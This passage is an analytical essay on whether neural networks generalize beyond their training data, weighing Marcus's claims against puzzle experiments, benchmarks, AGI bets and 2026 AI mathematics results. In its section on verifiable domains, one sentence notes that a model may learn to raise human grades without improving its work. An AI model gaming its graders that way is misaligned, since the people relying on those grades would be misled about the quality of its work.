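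Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues revived the question in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a language model writes before its answer. They trained small transformers from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other moves letters from the end of the string to the front. Applied in that order, they turn APPLE into NCCYR and then into RNCCY, and the model had to write both strings.

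The models were always right on new strings when the pair of operations was familiar. When they had trained on three of the four possible pairs and were tested on the fourth, they were right 0.01 percent of the time. A very small amount of further training on the missing pair fixed this. Models that had trained only on four-letter strings failed on shorter and longer ones, and often added or dropped letters to match the trained length. Extra symbols in the prompt also lowered accuracy.

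The test with the fourth pair has the same structure as [111]. Each operation had appeared in both first and second place, so the new pair was inside the 1998 training space, where Marcus made no general prediction. The failure therefore fits his later claim, though his earlier one did not cover it. It is weak evidence about large models, because two operations offer very little variety. Li and Webb's networks also failed to learn abstract roles from a narrow range of examples, but learned them from a wide range.

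### A puzzle that is too easy

In a cleaner test, the journalist Aatish Bhatia trained a small transformer on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia (2026) explains in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* that the training data were a million random boards, each with a solution from a conventional algorithm. The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards. But when given a board one move from the solution, it made a few moves and then tried an impossible one. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent.

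Only about one board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a random sample of a million would be likely to contain none. Yet each tile had appeared in each square about 62,500 times. If each combination of tile and square is a feature, the three definitions give different verdicts:

| Starting board | Unseen feature value? | Outside the convex hull? | Rare kind of board? | Result |
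|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random board | No | Yes | No | 99.9 percent solved |
| One move from solved | No | Yes | Yes | Failed |

Only the statistical definition separates the successes from the failure, and it does so only if boards are grouped by how close they are to the solution. The solved board is exactly as likely as any other single board, but it belongs to a rare group. This grouping is natural because it matches the length of the solution. Inputs in ordinary language can be grouped in countless ways, so it is much easier to find a grouping afterwards that makes a failure look like an outlier.

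The result also shows that near-perfect accuracy may be weak evidence of understanding. Every solution in the training data passed through a board one move from the end, so the model had often made the right last move, but it had not learned to start from such a board. A person who could solve random boards would have no trouble with the easy ones.

The model trained on nothing but these solutions, so its failure does not show that large models would fail in the same way. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* described how models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, failed at sliding puzzles and other simple tasks. Its author was certain that training on those tasks would fix the failures, but argued that broad training should have made such special training unnecessary. That is a fair objection to the claim that models reason generally,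 but it becomes harder to test each time models are trained on the tasks they failed.

Some apparent failures to extrapolate come from the training method instead. Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and colleagues studied why transformers fail to learn to multiply two four-digit numbers (summarized in the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*). With standard training, their models stayed below 1 percent accuracy, even though the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. A model that was given the intermediate steps at first, then gradually trained without them, reached 100 percent. This counts against Marcus's 2023 statement that a language model "never" induces an algorithm for multiplication, at least for numbers of a fixed length.

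### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which are language models trained to write long chains of thought. They used four puzzles that can be made larger step by step. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, or 127 for seven discs and 255 for eight.

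Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on the smallest puzzles, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both solved none of the large ones. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones. Supplying the algorithm in the prompt did not help.

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus wrote that the study "echoes and amplifies the training distribution argument" he had made since 1998. He pointed out that Anthropic's Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with seven discs less than 80 percent of the time and almost never solved it with eight. But the puzzle is an odd example of a problem outside the training data. Marcus noted that many libraries of code for solving it are available on the web. The eight-disc version also contains no unfamiliar symbols. Training data rarely contain a complete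 written list of the 255 moves it requires, so the study mainly tested whether a model can carry out a known procedure over many steps.

Alex Lawsen replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote with Claude, partly as a joke. The paper had errors of its own. It argued, among other things, that the models had to print every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, 13 discs need about 82,000, so no model could have passed. But eight discs need only about 2,550, so the limit does not explain why models failed with eight.

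Occasional slips don't explain the failure either. If a model completes 127 moves 80 percent of the time and is equally likely to make an error at each move, it should complete 255 moves about 64 percent of the time, but Claude's success rate was close to zero. Lawsen noted that models sometimes stopped writing out the moves and described the pattern instead, which may be part of the reason. When he asked models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, they did so correctly.

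He was also right in his other main point, that some of the test puzzles had no solution. In one puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a boat under certain restrictions. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple team had counted the models' answers as failures. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable versions of the river puzzle, a reasoning model solved it with more than 100 pairs. The model still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs. Of the four puzzles, the river crossing therefore no longer counts as evidence against the models, but the Tower of Hanoi still shows a real weakness.

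Marcus granted that many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight discs, but said artificial general intelligence should combine human adaptability with the reliability of a computer. That is a sensible demand, but it differs from his 1998 argument, which relied on people succeeding where networks failed. Current models can also get around the problem in practice by running programs they write, which Marcus regards as help from symbolic code outside the network.

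### Easy questions for frontier models

By late 2026 the leading models were proving open conjectures in mathematics, and tests of what they cannot do had moved to questions that almost anyone can answer. SimpleBench has more than 200 trick questions in text about everyday situations, on which nine people averaged 83.7 percent. Its makers used to say that this beat every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9 percent, but they have since crossed that statement out.

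*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably models answer such questions. Its 544 prompts come in groups of four close variants, developed from questions chosen partly because a failure would be surprising. One prompt requires the model to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front with no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across a group.

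Much of that drop comes from requiring four correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with random errors, meets that requirement 88.5 percent of the time. The five best models also solved every group at least once in four tries. If some groups had been beyond what their training allowed, the errors would have been concentrated in those groups. Instead, the models could solve nearly everything on the exam, but not consistently.

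Rewording has a similar effect. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports results for 21 models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that has been public since 2021. The typical model solved 93.8 percent of the problems in their original wording, 97.8 percent in at least one wording and 77.8 percent in every wording. The original wording is the most likely to have been in the training data, but the models did not do systematically better or worse on it. Closeness to the training text therefore cannot fully explain which questions they get wrong.

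The weakness persists most clearly in vision, which accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers in the study by Kelly and colleagues. Longer reasoning helped much less there than with text. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, the best of eight models answered 65.6 percent correctly when it had three tries at each. No model answered more than 27.5 percent of the counting questions correctly. The makers selected questions that are hard for models, so these scores exaggerate the gap between models and people in ordinary use.

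Studies of image-recognition networks suggest one reason. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, while others kept the texture of an object, such as fur, but lost its outline. All of the more than 200 networks did worse than people when only the overall shape could identify the object, according to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* used pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Five leading networks named the object by its shape in 35 percent of trials, compared with 87 percent for people, but only the people were told to attend to shape.

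A silhouette contains no new pixel values, so if each pixel is a feature, these pictures are inside the training space as Marcus defined it in 1998. They are unusual compared with the photographs these networks train on, for which relying on texture works well. This is good evidence for Marcus's looser claim in vision. However, it concerns specialized classifiers and does not show how much of frontier models' trouble with counting mugs also comes from relying on texture.

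## What the argument implies for AI timelines

Marcus argues that human-level AI is not near because neural networks still have trouble with unusual cases. This conclusion goes well beyond his 1998 result because it depends on what developers can build and how soon. The strongest challenge to it so far came in 2026, when AI systems solved many famous open problems in mathematics. Marcus and his critics disagree about whether this ability carries over to work that machines cannot check.

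### From outliers to a forecast

The inference has three premises and a conclusion:

1. General intelligence requires reliable handling of new and unusual cases.
2. Neural networks trained on examples lack this reliability.
3. More data of the same kind will not supply it.
4. Therefore scaling, which means training larger networks on more data, will not by itself produce human-level AI soon.

Marcus stated the third premise in *Breaking news*: "There will never be enough data; there will always be outliers." In his essay on outliers, he wrote that once you realize the outlier problem has no general solution, "you can't think we are close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

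He supported the third premise with research on models that learn from images and captions. In 2024, Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues found that such models needed exponentially more data to improve by a constant amount. If accuracy rises by 5 points with each tenfold increase in data, for example, going from 80 to 95 percent takes 1,000 times as much data, which may not exist. This is a good reason to expect plain scaling to become expensive, but it applies only while developers keep adding the same kind of data.

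The premise was easier to defend in 1998, because training on more even numbers could not have taught Marcus's network to copy odd ones. An outlier in the later sense can become an ordinary case if developers add examples of it to the training data, so Marcus has to assume that the data will always miss some important outliers.

The conclusion also does not imply a date for AGI. Marcus wrote that AGI requires alternative approaches that generalize better. If someone found one next year, AGI could be close even if all three premises were true. A long timeline needs the further premise that nobody will find such an approach soon, which the 1998 argument does not support.

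### Failures that later models fixed

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that OpenAI would quickly fix many flaws in its image generator, DALL-E. He pointed out that Marcus had published lists of mistakes by OpenAI's language models and that later versions had fixed most of them. Marcus granted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2, but thought both lacked a model of the world. He offered to bet that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis would find many failures of reasoning within a day of getting access to GPT-4.

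On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander declined the bet because he expected the same thing. He disagreed with Marcus about what the failures showed. GPT-2 had about 1 billion adjustable weights and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and a very rough guess for the human brain is 100 trillion. Each model solved problems that the one before could not, and Marcus had not named any type of reasoning problem that later models would still be unable to solve. Alexander did not think this proved that scaling would work. He put the odds at close to 50–50 and objected to Marcus's confidence that it would fail.

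He also asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had put to GPT-3. She got 73 percent right and GPT-3 got 63 percent. One child is very little evidence about children in general, but the example shows a gap in Marcus's reasoning. Nobody concludes from her mistakes that she lacks the machinery adults use, so a network's mistakes cannot by themselves show that it lacks that machinery.

Among other forecasts, Alexander then gave a 97 percent chance that before 2030 there would be a language model that Marcus would admit was significantly better, and a 66 percent chance that there would be one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. The first forecast has in effect come true. The second is close to coming true, since the best models answer nearly all of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, though less consistently than they should.

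Since 2022, developers have relied less on collecting more text of the same kind. They generate synthetic data, training examples made by a program or another model. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also give models tools such as code interpreters, so that a model needs to write a correct program instead of doing every step itself. If these methods keep widening what models train on, few important cases may remain outside the training space. For example, the small transformers that failed on an unfamiliar pair of operations needed very little extra training to handle it.

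Marcus can answer that developers must know which cases to add, and that new cases like the overturned trailer keep arising. This is a fair point about cars and other systems where one rare mistake can kill someone. It is weaker as an argument against AGI, because people also fail in rare situations, and an AI system would only have to handle them about as well as people do.

### Bets with dates

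Marcus has offered several bets against forecasts he considers too optimistic. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk's view of the future of AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Two years later, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus publicly disagreed, and an investor, Damion Hankejh, offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Marcus recounted this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Marcus was right about 2025, when the best AI agents still failed at most of the work that freelancers do.

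His most detailed bet is with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks in December 2024:

- Four are tasks one might expect of ordinary adults: following a new film, following a new novel, writing short biographies without invented facts, and learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
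- Two require expert ability: writing legal briefs without invented cases, and writing bug-free programs of more than 10,000 lines to a plain-language description.
- Four match the most proficient people: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The first three allow little or no human involvement.

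Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the bet's tasks by the end of 2027, in which case Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, the bet favors Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91 percent. According to the terms, the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, and readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83 percent chance of winning.

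All ten tasks remain formally open until a panel of judges decides the result. AI has come closest on the task of translating mathematical proofs into checkable form. By late 2026 it had translated many of its own proofs, some of them enormous, but the agreed test requires success on 20 out of 20 published papers from different areas of mathematics. AI has also settled major mathematical problems with little human help, so the discovery task may also be within reach if the judges accept mathematics as science.

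Even if Brundage gets both of those, he still needs six of the other eight. The film, novel, biography, brief and program tasks require reliability, and the best models still make occasional mistakes on easy questions. The film task also depends on vision, the models' weakest area. The video game task tests how fast a system learns something new, which mathematical results do not measure. The book and screenplay tasks depend on taste, so better proofs are not evidence that models will succeed at those either.

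### The mathematics of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 372 results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63 percent of them as full solutions. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are distributed. They published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

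*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported that an independent check of all 175,187 files found no errors and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. By early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

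Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. His first reason was that Alpöge had guided the work for months and current AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge's timeline for the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November. He described steering Claude toward the right combination of ideas, but also wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", partly in an area of number theory he had not mastered.

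Human guidance was not essential for other results. OpenAI said that one AI agent had produced almost all of the 372 results from one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The 372 included a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* also lists significant autonomous contributions by July. Marcus may be right about what this proof required in November, but inferring a lasting limit from one proof would be risky.

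His second reason was that the proof depended on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people had built over many years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. Lean clearly helps to establish which results are right. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. It is less clear how much Lean helps a model find a proof. Leech and colleagues reported that only 42 percent of OpenAI's results came with complete certificates. Even so, the model may have used Lean in training.

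Marcus also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long and, as far as he had heard, had not yet introduced any new techniques. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that within a week Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof's Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

The October results give better evidence about novelty. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper horribly written but said that it introduced a completely new kind of code (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) quotes another mathematician, Roman Sauer, who recognized one of his favorite tricks in the solutions to two very different problems and called them "deeply creative".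 Applying a known idea in an unexpected place is a form of generalization, and it is hard to dismiss as repetition of similar examples.

Finally, Marcus compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which relied on brute force and had little use elsewhere. The comparison understates how general the new systems are. Deep Blue could not even play checkers, as Alexander had remarked in 2022, while OpenAI's model solved problems across most broad areas of mathematics. Marcus is right that success across mathematics does not guarantee success outside it. He added that Anthropic's shares had hardly moved after the announcement, but share prices depend more on expected profits than on how well a system generalizes.

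Marcus (2026) had been less certain in October, when he wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that OpenAI's system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or a clever use of Lean and synthetic data "with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had not disclosed its methods or failure rate. Three days later, Leech and colleagues reported that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result on roughly 9 percent. That rate is low, but these were problems that mathematicians had failed to solve. Marcus's complaint about methods was stronger, since OpenAI had released the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

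Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, drew a different lesson. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the methods should extend to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. He also argued that the Riemann hypothesis was a fair test because people had named it in advance as a warning sign, so nobody could say that AI had picked a famous problem that happened to suit it. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

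The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was also shaken. OpenAI's model had also determined exactly how fast the time needed to multiply matrices must grow as the matrices get larger. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had never expected part of this proof to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous problem in his field. In September, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) had criticized people who dismiss each achievement and name a new one that would change their minds. He recalled that even skeptical colleagues would once have taken AI solving such problems as a sign that it was time to panic.

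This criticism applies only partly to Marcus. He had agreed in advance to count translating proofs in his bet with Brundage, but only as one of ten tasks. Aaronson himself knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expected their ideas to become useful eventually.

### Does the ability carry over?

In a verifiable domain, a machine can check whether an answer is right. A developer can have a model attempt millions of problems and train it on the attempts that pass the check, so the model can learn from solutions that no person wrote. Business plans and biographies can't be checked this way. People have to grade them, which is slow and expensive, and a model may learn to get higher grades without doing better work.

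Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and they have. His critics can accept this, since ability could still spread to other fields in at least two ways. Habits learned in mathematics, such as breaking a problem into parts and looking for errors, could help with other work. Or AI could speed up AI research, much of which consists of writing code and running tests, and so produce better methods for open-ended tasks. Yudkowsky fears the second route, which could work even if mathematical skill transferred poorly.

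The Remote Labor Index gives some evidence from outside mathematics. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects, and it measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the company's previous model.

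This is hard to reconcile with the idea that recent progress is confined to formal proofs. People judge whether a project succeeds, and most freelance work has no library like mathlib. But the result does not show that training on mathematics caused the improvement, because developers may also have trained their models on similar projects. The best agent still fell short of the professional on more than half the projects.

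Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. That supports Marcus's view that mathematics is a poor guide to everything else. But performance on open-ended tasks may still be improving, since both kinds of performance can rise while the gap between them grows. Kapoor and his coauthors expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. Slow effects on society are therefore compatible with fast technical progress, and they would not show that Marcus was right about outliers.

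### Would neurosymbolic success vindicate Marcus?

A language model that works with Lean is a neurosymbolic system, because it joins a neural network to a symbolic tool. Marcus has long argued that the brain is such a hybrid and that AI needs to be one too. The success of these systems in mathematics gives some support to his advice on how to build AI, but it also weakens his case for a long timeline. Developers added symbolic tools to large neural networks while continuing to scale them. The more these tools explain recent progress, the less useful the limits of neural networks alone are for predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

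The results give less support to his scientific claim that extending a rule to new cases requires symbol manipulation. When a language model uses a calculator, the calculator does the symbolic work, but Lean mainly checks proofs that someone or something else has to come up with. In the 2026 proofs, many of the ideas came from the network. Marcus could reply that the network manipulates symbols internally, as the experiments on transformers suggest, but those transformers learned to do so through training.

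In a 2022 response to the exchange between Marcus and Alexander, Pinker separated the cognitive science question of whether people think as GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether larger networks will produce better AI. A machine can match or exceed a natural system while working differently, as airplanes do. He pointed out that GPT-3 had trained on about half a trillion words, which he compared to 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak fairly well after three years. Marcus could therefore be right about the human mind even if large networks came to do everything that people can. Pinker doubted that these networks would stop making the kinds of mistakes Marcus had found, and he considered "general intelligence" too vague a goal to forecast.

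Alexander also forecast a 66 percent chance that AGI would descend from deep learning without a major shift toward neurosymbolic systems that people deliberately add. Lean makes the forecast hard to score, because people built the tool but the networks learned to use it.
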